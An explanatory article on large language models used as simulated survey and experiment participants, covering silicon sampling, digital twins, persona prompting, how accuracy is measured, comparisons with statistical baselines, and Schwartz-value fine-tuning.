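# Large language models as simulated participants in social and health experiments

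## What a simulated participant is and what it is asked to predict

A simulated participant is a large language model prompted or trained to answer as a particular person, or a particular kind of person, would answer in a study. Researchers in psychology, economics, political science and public health use simulated participants to estimate how people will respond to a survey question, a message or an offer. Some call them synthetic participants, and a group of them is called a silicon sample. Researchers use them mostly because people are slow and expensive to recruit and some groups rarely answer surveys, while a model returns thousands of answers quickly and cheaply. How far those answers can be trusted depends on what the researcher wants to predict, but researchers often cite studies that test one kind of prediction as evidence for another.

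### What the model does when it answers as someone else

A large language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of writing. To produce text, the program picks a next word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same opening can lead to different continuations.

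To simulate a participant, a researcher writes a description of a person, called a persona, adds a question and lets the model continue the text. *AI polls are fake polls*, an April 2026 article in the newsletter Silver Bulletin, gives the example of describing a white, college-educated woman who lives in Utah and earns $70,000 a year, asking a survey question, and repeating this a few thousand times with other profiles. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) identifies people only by a title and a surname. One of its prompts explains that Mr. Wagner has $10 to split and offers Ms. Huang $4, then stops just before the word that says whether she accepts or rejects. The researcher can let the model fill in the word or read off the probability it assigns to each of the two words, which is the share of runs that would produce that word if the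 number of runs were unlimited.

Even a setup this small involves choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) examines four of them: the model, the setting that controls how random or how heavily reasoned its answers are, the amount of demographic detail, and the method of sampling answers on a scale.

The reason to expect humanlike answers from this procedure is that people wrote the training text. Books, news reports and web forums record many people arguing and explaining themselves, and a model that predicts the next line of a forum argument well has to capture how different kinds of people react. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, compares a model trained to predict text to an author who must work out the psychology of every character. The persona in the prompt narrows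 down which character the model writes next.

There are also reasons for doubt. People who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any population, and their actions sometimes contradict what they say. Developers also train public chat models further, rewarding helpful and accurate responses until the model answers by default as a single character, which Marks and colleagues call the Assistant. They argue that the model still draws on other characters from its training text, though they are unsure how complete their account is. A chat model told to answer as a retired farmer may therefore answer as a well-informed assistant imagines a farmer would.

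### Four things a simulation can predict

A randomized experiment is the standard way to find out whether something works. Suppose a health authority wants to know whether a text-message reminder raises flu vaccination. It recruits 2,000 adults and randomly assigns 1,000 to each of two groups, called arms. The message arm receives the reminder and the control arm receives nothing. By the end of the winter, 340 people in the message arm and 300 in the control arm have had the vaccine. The treatment effect is the difference between the two vaccination rates, 34% minus 30%, or 4 percentage points. Because the assignment was random, the researchers can attribute this difference to the message, allowing for chance.

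A model could try to predict the distribution of answers (such as the share of people who get vaccinated), the treatment effect, the choice of one named participant, or a participant's whole series of decisions over several winters. Predicting one of these well does not mean it will predict the others well, as three invented simulations of the same trial show.

| | Vaccinated, control arm | Vaccinated, message arm | Treatment effect |
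|---|---|---|---|
| The trial | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| Simulation A | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| Simulation B | 32% | 32% | none |
| Simulation C | 0% | 0% | none |

Simulation A predicts twice the real level of vaccination but gets the effect exactly right. Simulation B is within two percentage points of the real level in both arms but misses the effect entirely. In simulation C, every simulated participant declines. This is an absurd picture of the population, but it is correct for 1,360 of the 2,000 real people (68%), because they did decline.

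A model can fail to reproduce a distribution of answers even when it can describe that distribution correctly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a chat-style model that gave the same answer in all 200 separate runs. When the researchers asked it once for the whole distribution, it correctly put the split at 70 to 30. A silicon sample built one participant at a time would have shown everyone giving the same answer.

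The treatment effect depends on the difference between arms, so an error that is equal in both arms cancels out. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) try to predict this effect across 70 survey experiments.

To predict one person's answer, researchers often build a digital twin, a simulated participant based on that person's earlier answers. Because people contradict themselves, a fair standard for a twin's accuracy is below 100%. Some of the studies reviewed in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) therefore divide a twin's accuracy by the accuracy with which the person repeats their own answers two weeks later. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), an article in the magazine *Science News*, reports on a study in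 which twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were based on.

A series of decisions is harder to predict than a single one because each step depends on the one before. If the model predicts a person's second decision from its own guess about the first, an early mistake can affect later predictions. Researchers seldom check for this. According to *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), studies that simulate social media debates compare only the overall outcome with human data or a mathematical model, so they don't show whether individual steps match what a person would do. The same paper paired simulated participants with real ones and compared their opinions afterwards. Some models differed significantly from their human counterparts and others did not.

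### Silicon samples and Turing Experiments

Two papers from 2023 shaped most later work. In one, Lisa Argyle and colleagues at Brigham Young University introduced silicon sampling, using OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. They took real respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, wrote a short first-person backstory for each from the survey data, and had the model complete a sentence about that person's vote. For 2012, the model gave Mitt Romney an average probability of 39.1%, compared with his 40.4% share among the human respondents. For Donald Trump, it gave 43.2% compared with 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% compared with 41.2% in 2020, an election held after the model's training text ended. The backstories included party identification and political ideology, which strongly predict how someone votes.

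Argyle and colleagues called this kind of match algorithmic fidelity, meaning that the relationships between backgrounds, attitudes and ideas in the model's answers mirror those in human groups. They did not claim that the model could stand in for a specific individual.

Later evidence is mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a study in which adding a country label to the prompt raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages in a European survey from roughly zero to 0.52, though the correlation varied widely between questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a fast and a slow method of generating samples with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and both produced samples that diverged meaningfully from the human ones.

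Aher and colleagues studied behaviour rather than opinions. In their Turing Experiment, a model simulates a whole group of participants in a known study, and the researchers compare the simulated findings with the human ones. They chose four classic studies. Three replicated with text-davinci-002, the largest of the five OpenAI models they first tried, and smaller models did worse.

- In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. People tend to refuse unfair offers even though refusing costs them money. The simulated players almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, which matches human behaviour closely. The smallest models accepted at the same rate whatever the offer.
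- Garden path sentences are grammatical but look wrong on first reading, such as "The old man the boat." Simulated participants misjudged them as people do.
- In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, an authority figure orders participants to give a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks, which are in fact fake. Of Milgram's 40 participants, 26 (65%) went on to the end. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 did. With only 40 people on the human side, chance alone could produce a gap of that size.

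The simulation of the fourth study, on the wisdom of crowds, failed because the newer models did not reproduce the spread of human guesses. When many people guess a quantity, their guesses vary widely, but the median is close to the truth. Francis Galton found in 1907 that 787 guesses at the weight of an ox had a median only 9 pounds off, although the middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds. With text-davinci-003, most simulated participants gave the exact answer to all ten general-knowledge questions, including the melting point of aluminium (660 degrees centigrade). ChatGPT and GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

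Aher and colleagues named this the hyper-accuracy distortion. They suspected that it came from the training that makes chat models more truthful, because older models did not show it. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) reports a parallel case, which suggests that the problem is real but uneven. A fine-tuned model (one given further training on chosen data) answered 81% of a core set of knowledge questions correctly, while the participants it was meant to simulate answered 63% correctly. On a longer additional set, the participants scored 65% and the model 60%. The model did not reliably predict which questions a given person would get right.

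Aher and colleagues raise one reservation about the three successes. The models' training data almost certainly included accounts of these experiments, so the models may have recalled the results rather than predicted them. This problem is called leakage. To guard against it, the researchers wrote new garden path sentences, new knowledge questions and a new obedience scenario, but no new version of the Ultimatum Game.

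### Bias, variance, calibration and overconfidence

Bias is error that stays the same however many simulated participants a researcher runs. In simulation A, the level of 60% instead of 30% is bias, and a million more runs would not remove it. Variance is error from chance. Two samples of 100 people from the same town will give somewhat different results, and larger samples will differ less. Recht (2026) notes in *Polls Without People* that a few hundred people are enough to reduce chance error on a yes-or-no question to a few percentage points, whatever the size of the population, provided the sample is truly random.

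It is easy to mistake precision for accuracy in a silicon sample because simulated participants cost almost nothing. Ten thousand of them produce a tiny margin of error, but that margin measures only how consistently the model answers, not how closely its answers match those of real people.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities or effect sizes match what happens. For example, if it gives each of 100 people a 30% chance of getting vaccinated, about 30 of them do. Overconfident predictions are more extreme or more certain than the evidence warrants. A model might give a 95% chance to things that happen 70% of the time, or predict a 12-point effect where the trial finds a 4-point one. Hullman and colleagues describe two large comparisons with human experiments in which models overestimated the effects. A model can rank ten messages correctly from weakest to strongest and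 still exaggerate the effect of each. Its predictions may then be good enough for choosing a message, but they are useless for working out how many extra vaccines to order.

### Piloting, forecasting, and replacing or supplementing people

How much these errors matter depends on how researchers use the answers. Piloting requires the least accuracy. Researchers run a planned study on simulated participants to find confusing instructions, get a hint of the direction of an effect or choose between designs, and then test the chosen version on people. Argyle and colleagues proposed this use, and one of their simulated studies cost $29. A misleading pilot wastes some effort, and at worst leads researchers to drop a design that would have worked.

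In forecasting, a model predicts a number that is later checked against the real study's result. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested models on preregistered studies whose results first appeared in 2026. To avoid leakage, it used models whose training ended before the results came out. The models forecast 889 treatment effects from 39 papers. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, a unit that allows comparison across outcomes measured on different scales, and its forecasts were clearly more accurate than assuming every effect was zero. Its average error was larger, at 0.093, so a minority of forecasts missed by much more than the typical one.

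Replacing people with simulated participants requires the most from a model, because no human data will be collected that could expose its mistakes. Hullman and colleagues argue that, even under optimistic conditions, a good match between simulated and human results in one study cannot rule out systematic bias in the next, so direct substitution is unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis. Some organizations still use models in place of people. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses, based on figures from Aaru, a company that sells simulated samples. Axios acknowledged only in a later edit that the respondents were language models.

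Supplementing adds simulated answers to a human sample. If researchers use the human answers to estimate and remove the model's error, they can get a more precise result for the same money, though the gain may be modest. Simply pooling the two sets of answers does not remove the error. According to *AI polls are fake polls*, the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real respondents in one of its polls, an approach that even a co-founder of a company selling simulated samples found hard to defend.

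### Is a survey a measurement or a forecast?

Whether a model may ever replace respondents depends on whether opinion polls are measurements or forecasts, a question Recht (2026) raises in *Frontiers in Making up People*. In Recht's terms, a forecast predicts a quantity that does not exist yet, such as the number of ballots that will be cast for a candidate. A measurement must be tied to something that exists and can be quantified. The share of likely voters who would choose the candidate today is much less clearly defined than a ballot count, and no one can check it directly.

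Forecasters may use any method that works, including a language model. Some experts predict elections from presidential approval, economic growth and incumbency without interviewing voters, and the vote count shows how well the method worked. Measurement, however, requires some contact with the thing measured, and a silicon sample has none. Nate Silver, the founder of Silver Bulletin, gives the example of young Black men who voted for Trump, a group that pollsters struggle to reach. A model may estimate their views sensibly from past patterns, but it will not detect a shift in those views.

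Polls already rely partly on modeling. Few people answer them, so the raw answers are biased. Pollsters weight each demographic group to its share of the population, assuming that those who answer resemble those in the same group who do not. Where a group has too few respondents, pollsters use a statistical model to estimate its answers. Anyone who fully trusts the model can then drop the interviews. In *Unreal Is Here* (2026), Recht describes silicon sampling as the logical conclusion of this practice, blames the habit of judging polls by how well they predict elections, and argues that prediction is not what polls are for.

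Ben Warner, co-founder of the simulation company Electric Twin, offers the best industry defence of simulated samples. Warner told Silver Bulletin that polls and simulated samples serve different purposes, and that the failures of simple academic set-ups do not show that heavily engineered ones must fail. But Warner also doubted that any other data would beat asking a person how they will vote.

Despite this scepticism, Recht calls language models excellent at prediction and cites Vivalt's results. The disputes centre on measurement. When the Pew Research Center found that silicon samples differed from real ones, Recht asked which was right, since the human answers came from an online panel with problems of its own. The economist Marcelo Medeiros makes a similar distinction for economic research in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and Natural Language Processing* (2026), which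 advises treating any AI output as a prediction, a measurement or a simulation, because each has to meet different statistical requirements.

An experiment falls on both sides of Recht's line. The vaccination trial measures the effect of the text message, and a model can forecast the result, which can then be used to score the forecast. If the health authority cancels the trial because the forecast looks convincing, it will have no measurement of the effect. The choice of outcome matters too. A clinic can count vaccinations from its records, but there is no such record of trust in vaccines, which the same trial might ask about on a five-point scale. For that question, a simulated answer predicts at most which box a person would tick.

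## Describing a person to the model, from demographic labels to digital twins

Persona prompting, the most common way to create a simulated participant, changes only the prompt. The persona can range from one line of demographic facts to the transcript of a two-hour interview. A longer description usually brings the model's answers closer to the person's own, but the gain is often small and depends on whether the added facts are relevant to the question.

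### Five steps from a person to an answer

The researcher first decides whether to simulate invented people or real ones. Invented people are enough for estimating a population's opinions, provided their mix of ages, incomes and other characteristics matches the population's. Simulating real people takes more work, but it lets the researcher compare each simulated answer with the real person's answer. The simulated sample will also have any imbalance found in the real one. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, recruited 1,052 American adults from an online panel, with quotas for characteristics such as age, race and education. But only 2.3% of them had no high school degree, against a target of 10.6%.

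Next, the researcher chooses which facts about the person to give the model. Demographic labels are the easiest to get, but Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, advise against relying on lines such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man." Such a line may steer the model towards text written by Hispanic men, but also towards blog posts about ethnicity. Training on human ratings may also have rewarded the model for assuming that people hold the typical views of their group. Using a name to suggest the group, as Aher and colleagues did, brings in other associations, such as between certain names and poverty. Anthis and colleagues recommend richer material, such as interviews or text the person has already written.

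The facts given to the model about a person must not include the answers it is asked to predict. Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairings of their survey and interview questions and dropped 27 survey questions that were too similar to an interview question.

The third step is to write the prompt. The invented examples below describe the same woman at three levels of detail. Each would end with the same request: "Did you get a flu vaccine last winter? Predict this person's answer. Reply with Yes or No only."

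With demographic labels:

> The person is a 58-year-old white woman who lives in Ohio. She finished high school, works part-time and describes her politics as moderate.

With questionnaire answers, of which a real prompt may hold hundreds:

> Self-rated health (excellent, good, fair, poor): good. Confidence in the people running medicine (a great deal, only some, hardly any): only some. "I worry a lot" (1 to 5): 4.

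With an interview, of which a real prompt would hold thousands of words:

> On her health, she said: "I cleaned offices for eleven years and hardly took a sick day. My sister had the flu shot once and spent a week in bed, so I never bothered. Then my grandson came two months early, and the nurse was very strict about who could hold him."

The interview does not state whether she got the vaccine, but it gives the model much more information about her than her age and home state do. The request also matters, because a prompt can tell the model to play the person or to predict what the person said. Anthis and colleagues suggest asking the model to predict, in the role of an expert, because chat models tend to be more agreeable than people.

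The fourth step, choosing the answer format, can change the results. Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, showed 56 invented social media posts to 1,511 Serbian adults and to simulated versions of them. Both could like, dislike, comment on or share a post, or do nothing. The real participants did nothing for 30% of the posts and disliked 20%, compared with 17% and 36% for the simulated ones.

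Finally, the researcher samples answers from the model. A setting called temperature controls how random they are, and at zero the model nearly always gives its most probable answer. Bojić and colleagues ran each combination of model, persona and post once, so they could not measure how much the answers vary between runs.

### What the 85% figure measures

The best-known result for detailed personas comes from Park and colleagues, whose simulated participants reproduced people's survey answers "85% as accurately" as the people themselves did when asked again. Each of the 1,052 participants talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script written by sociologists for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The script covered topics from the person's life story to their views on race and policing. The participants then answered 177 questions from the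 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and behaviour, and answered them again two weeks later. OpenAI's GPT-4o received each person's full transcript and predicted their first set of answers.

The model chose the same answer as the participant 68.85% of the time, while participants repeated their own answers from two weeks earlier 81.25% of the time, a ratio of 0.85.

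Dividing accuracy by participants' own consistency allows for their inconsistency, but it also makes weak predictors look strong. In a 2026 revision of the study, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and dropped the overlapping questions, predicting the most common answer for every participant was right 59.3% of the time. Participants' own consistency was 79.5%, so this method would score 75% after the division, despite using no information about the individual.

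| Source of the prediction (2026 revision) | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic labels | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic labels improved accuracy by about one percentage point over guessing the most common answer, and the interview added nine more. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% with a bullet-point summary of the transcript, so the model relied more on what people said than on how they said it. The interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave enough information to infer it for about four in ten. For example, a participant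 who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

The 2024 version reported that interviews beat questionnaire answers as a source of personas, but in the revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the two were equal. The reason is unclear because both the model and the rules for which questionnaire answers it could see had changed. The 2024 version also reported that interviews narrowed the gaps in accuracy between racial groups and between ideological groups. In the revision, interviews alone did not significantly narrow the ideological gap, and they widened the racial gap by 1.8 points compared with demographic labels.

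Adding more detail about each person did not improve predictions of behaviour in economic games. Participants played five games for real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic labels and 0.29 with interviews and survey answers combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show what people value but not how they act when money is at stake.

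Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour. They collected the data before founding it but revised the paper afterwards.

### Digital twins on questions they had not seen

Many questions in the General Social Survey resemble one another, so a model can do well on it without being able to predict how the same person will react to something new. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested this harder kind of prediction. It used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans each spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. Between April and June 2025, the researchers invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms and luxury goods to sharing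 false news. The studies measured 164 outcomes, and 1,784 people took part. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 received each participant's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, and answered the new questions as that person.

Peng and colleagues used two main measures, accuracy and correlation. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.833. Correlation measures whether people with higher scores have twins with higher scores. It is 0 if there is no relationship and 1 if the relationship is perfect.

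| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The baseline for accuracy was 0.629, the score for random answers. Giving the model a person's full set of answers instead of 14 demographic facts improved accuracy by only 0.002, a difference that chance could explain. The correlation improved more clearly but stayed weak, about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

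Digital twins can rank people more accurately without predicting any individual's answer more accurately. Suppose two people with the same demographic profile rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographic facts might both answer 3, while twins built from full records might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs of twins are off by one point for each person, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order.

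Peng and colleagues identified five ways in which the twins distorted human answers:

- They differed too little from one another (insufficient individuation). Their answers varied less than the human ones in 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- They relied on stereotypes. Twins with full records answered more like twins with only demographic facts than like the people they represented.
- They matched some groups better than others (representation bias). Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
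- They leaned in particular directions (ideological bias). Compared with their human counterparts, they were more trusting of other people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring algorithms.
- They knew too much and reasoned too well (hyper-rationality), much like the simulated participants who knew the melting point of aluminium.

One comparison also points to leakage. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stay with a preselected option, in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one.

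Changing the set-up helped little. The researchers tried several models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 at a temperature of zero still gave the best result, a correlation of 0.232. A summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the full record.

The 2026 revision by Park and colleagues is more encouraging on the first two distortions. With only demographic labels, Claude Opus 5.5 matched a simulation given no information about the person more often than it matched the person. With interviews and survey answers, it matched the person on 73% of answers and the uninformed simulation on 64%, and its answers were also closer to the person's than to those predicted from demographic facts. Hyper-rationality in the economic games did not shrink. This comparison used a newer model, but its survey questions were also much closer to the material in the prompt than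 the 19 new studies were, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the model.

### How much of the accuracy is the average answer

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a model can be accurate and still barely tell people apart. The paper splits each answer into the item mean, which is the average human answer to that question, and the person's deviation from it. Suppose people rate their trust in vaccines at 3.8 out of 5 on average, and one woman rates hers at 3, a deviation of −0.8. Predicting 3.8 for everyone requires no information about her, but it misses her answer by only 0.8 on a scale that spans four points, for an accuracy of 80%.

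The researchers tested this on four sets of human data, including the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues and the election survey that Argyle and colleagues had used with GPT-3. In all four, the average answer of the other participants predicted a participant's answer more accurately than the language model did, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale. For the digital twins, the average scored 76.9 and GPT-4.1 scored 75.8.

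The researchers then removed the item mean from both the human answers and the predictions and measured how much of the remaining variation the model explained. For the digital twins this was 0.10% with no persona, 2.19% with demographic facts and 4.44% with the full record. When they matched each participant with someone else's predictions, the figure fell to almost nothing, so the longer persona did carry information about the individual, though very little.

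Part of each deviation might be noise that no method could predict. To find out how much, Ahn and colleagues used questions that the Twin-2K-500 participants had answered twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in deviations was stable, and the model's predictions explained only about 5%. Most of the variation the model missed therefore came from lasting features of the person.

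Most of that stable part, 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points, came from people's reactions to particular questions. For example, a man might trust doctors more than most people do and still avoid vaccines because he faints at the sight of needles. The other 6.4 points came from a general tendency of some people to give higher answers than others on almost everything. The model recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

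How much of the variation the model captured depended on the subject. On ten questions about support for government policies, its question-specific predictions captured 13.4 percentage points of the variation. On 29 other questions they captured 0.4 points, although people's answers to these were nearly as stable. The data don't show whether the personas contained little information relevant to those 29 questions or the model failed to use it.

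The analysis also explains why earlier reports on the same digital twins seemed to conflict. The Twin-2K-500 paper reported that the twins were 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, while Peng and colleagues found that the twins barely told people apart. Ahn and colleagues recalculated the 88% figure as 89.0% and found that predicting the average for everyone, which doesn't distinguish between people at all, would score 92.6%. The correlations that Park and colleagues first reported need similar care because they were calculated across questions for each person, and a predictor can do well on that measure just by knowing which questions usually get high answers.

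Detailed personas can sometimes do more than recover the average. Park and colleagues' best simulation beat the most common answer by 13.5 points on the General Social Survey, and their data were not among the four sets that Ahn and colleagues tested. Comparing a model with the average also puts the model at a slight disadvantage, because the average comes from people who have already answered the question and the model has seen none of their answers. For a question that nobody has answered yet, there is no human average to use.

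### Comparison with older prediction methods

If some people have answered the question, a researcher can train an ordinary statistical model on their answers to predict everyone else's. A common choice is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts people by a series of simple splits, such as whether they are over 50.

*Simulating Public Opinion* (Miranda and Balbi, 2025) compared random forests with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, on ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. Both received up to 25 facts about each respondent, covering demographics, political attitudes and moral views. Unlike Gemma, the forest was also trained on the answers of two-thirds of the respondents. It predicted individuals' answers as well as Gemma or slightly better on most questions, but Gemma came closer to the overall distribution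 of answers on six of the ten. Gemma did best when the facts included attitudes or moral views. On gun regulation, the forest's F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed answers against false ones) was 0.33 higher than Gemma's when both had only demographic facts and 0.08 higher when each used its best set of facts.

In the same study, Gemma's match to the distribution of opinions on health insurance policy got worse when the model chose which facts to use. Miranda and Balbi suspect that it left out a relevant fact, whether the respondent had health insurance.

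Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, on growing numbers of participants. It needed about 180 people to match the digital twins' correlation and about 75 to match their accuracy. Even with 650 people, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the twins' weakness therefore came from the 500 background questions, which predict little about how someone will react in a new study. But the language model also did not make full use of the answers. Ahn and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the same records, which, like XGBoost, learned from other people's answers to the question. It explained 9.0% of the variation in deviations, about twice the language model's 4.4%.

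The Serbian study of social media reactions found much the same. Bojić and colleagues tested 27 models, and average accuracy rose from 69.6% with demographic facts to 71.5% with the full persona. The choice of model mattered far more, with accuracy ranging from 62.9% to 76.3%. In a second test, the models only had to predict whether a person would like or dislike a post. GPT-5.2 was right 67.0% of the time, while always predicting "like" would have been right 69.7% of the time.

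GPT-5.2 may still have learned something from the personas. Always predicting "like" is often right but can't identify the exceptions, as in the earlier simulation in which everyone declines the flu vaccine. Bojić and colleagues therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for any method that gives everyone the same answer and 1 for perfect prediction. GPT-5.2 scored 0.30. A random forest that used demographic facts and each person's past rate of liking posts, but not the text of the posts, scored 0.15. The best method, at 0.36, was a simple classifier that works from the words in the persona and the post, but it had the advantage of training on the same participants' reactions to other posts.

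Relevance again mattered more than length. Averaged over the four models in the second test, accuracy on news and politics posts was 61.9% when the persona included the person's views on the topic and 58.7% when it did not. For entertainment posts, the difference was 1.3 points.

### When a longer persona is worth its cost

Detailed personas are hard to justify for estimating a population average if the researcher can reach even a few people. The digital twins' average answer was off by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues equate with the error from surveying roughly ten randomly chosen people. In the 2026 revision by Park and colleagues, interviews and survey answers cut the error to 0.16 standard deviations, from 0.31 with demographic labels. By the same rough calculation, an error of 0.16 is equivalent to surveying about 40 people.

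The case for interviewing participants is stronger when a researcher wants to know how individuals differ and plans to ask many questions over time. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, or about $63,000 in total. They recommend this kind of expense only when the simulations will serve many purposes and the interview covers the right subject. An interview about fashion would be a poor basis for predicting exercise habits. Existing survey records may work as well as new interviews, and a summary may work as well as the full text and cost less per prompt.

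The right baseline depends on the data available. If some people have answered the question, the simulation should first beat the average or most common answer, then a random forest or regression trained on those people. If nobody has answered it, the researcher can run the same model with only demographic facts and with no persona to see whether the longer description changes the predictions. Some human answers are still needed to check whether the changes are improvements.

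For a flu vaccination campaign, the most useful fact to add to the persona is probably whether the person got the vaccine last winter. One question is enough to find this out, and in the data Ahn and colleagues analysed, a person's own earlier answer was a far better predictor than everything else in the record.

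## Value injection and other training on human data

Researchers can also fine-tune the model so that it answers like a certain person or group without a persona in the prompt. Some train it on people's values, hoping that a few values explain many opinions. Others train it on the recorded answers of participants in past experiments. Value training needs little data about each person, but it has improved answers only modestly outside value questionnaires. Training on past experiments has brought simulated answers closer to human ones in studies outside the training data, though mainly in the overall distribution of answers rather than in what each individual says.

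### Ten values and a questionnaire

Value training is based on a theory by the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Writing for the European Social Survey (2023), a large survey held across Europe every two years, Schwartz describes values as "deeply rooted, abstract orientations" that help guide or explain people's opinions and actions. The theory arranges ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite, so a person who puts security first tends to care less about excitement.

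The survey measures these values with 21 short portraits of a person, such as someone who seeks every chance to have fun. Respondents tick one of six boxes for each portrait, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". Each value has two portraits, except universalism, which has three. A person's score for a value is the average of their answers to its portraits. The survey codes "very much like me" as 1, so GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends reversing the codes before averaging to make 6 mean most important.

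Take the invented 58-year-old woman from Ohio. One security portrait is very much like her and the other is like her, which gives 6 and 5 after reversal and a score of 5.5. Her full profile might be:

| Value | What it covers | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 3.5 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | 2.0 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.0 |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | 2.5 |
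| Power | Status, control over people and resources | 2.0 |
| Security | Safety and stability | 5.5 |
| Conformity | Restraint, not upsetting others | 4.0 |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | 4.5 |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to her | 5.0 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 4.3 |

Some people give high ratings to every item, so researchers usually subtract each person's average from their scores, as Borg and Bardi explain. Her average over the 21 answers is 3.67, so security becomes +1.83 and power −1.67. These centred scores show which values matter most to her. The method described next uses the uncentred scores because it needs targets between 1 and 6.

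### Training a model on one profile

Kang, Park and colleagues (2023) introduced the value injection method in *From Values to Opinions*. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, Meta's small open model, on a public collection of about 8,000 arguments about social issues. Each argument has a conclusion (a proposal such as abandoning school uniforms), a stance for or against it, a premise that gives the reason, and labels for the values the premise expresses. They used the same arguments for every target profile and changed only the training answers.

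One of the two training tasks, argument generation, teaches the model which arguments a person would make. For the Ohio woman it works like this:

1. The researcher picks an argument from the collection. One supports abandoning school uniforms because many parents cannot afford them, and its label is security.
2. The researcher looks up her score for every value on the label and keeps the lowest. Here the only score is 5.5.
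3. If the lowest score is at least 3, the training answer says that she would make this argument. Otherwise it says that she would not.
4. The model receives the conclusion alone, and training makes the chosen answer more probable.

When an argument is labeled with several values, a person's lowest score on those values determines whether the model learns that they would make it. Suppose an argument opposes compulsory flu vaccination for nurses because people should choose their own risks, and its labels are self-direction and stimulation. If a woman scores 3.5 on self-direction and 2.0 on stimulation, the model learns that she would not make the argument, because 2.0 is below the threshold of 3. Kang and colleagues reason that people seldom make an argument that rests on a value they care little about.

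In the other task, question answering, the model is given the whole argument as a statement and chooses one of the questionnaire's six options for how well it describes the person. The training answer includes the value, how important it is to her and a number. Her security score of 5.5 becomes 5 half the time and 6 the other half, and her universalism score of 4.33 becomes 4 two-thirds of the time and 5 one-third. The numbers therefore average to her actual scores. An argument with two labels produces two training examples.

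The number depends only on the value score, so an argument for a proposal and an argument against it get the same number if both appeal to security. The model therefore learns which kinds of reason matter to her, but not which side she would take when both sides appeal to security.

### How Kang and colleagues tested it

To get realistic profiles, the researchers used European Social Survey data to compute the ten scores for 54,763 people in 28 countries. A clustering algorithm sorted these people into 100 groups with similar scores, and each group's average became a target profile. The average for each country was also a target profile, which brought the total to 128. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each profile.

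The comparison models received the profile in the prompt instead. LLaMA-7B without the added training received either the ten scores alone or the scores and a definition of each value. The May 2023 version of ChatGPT received both scores and definitions.

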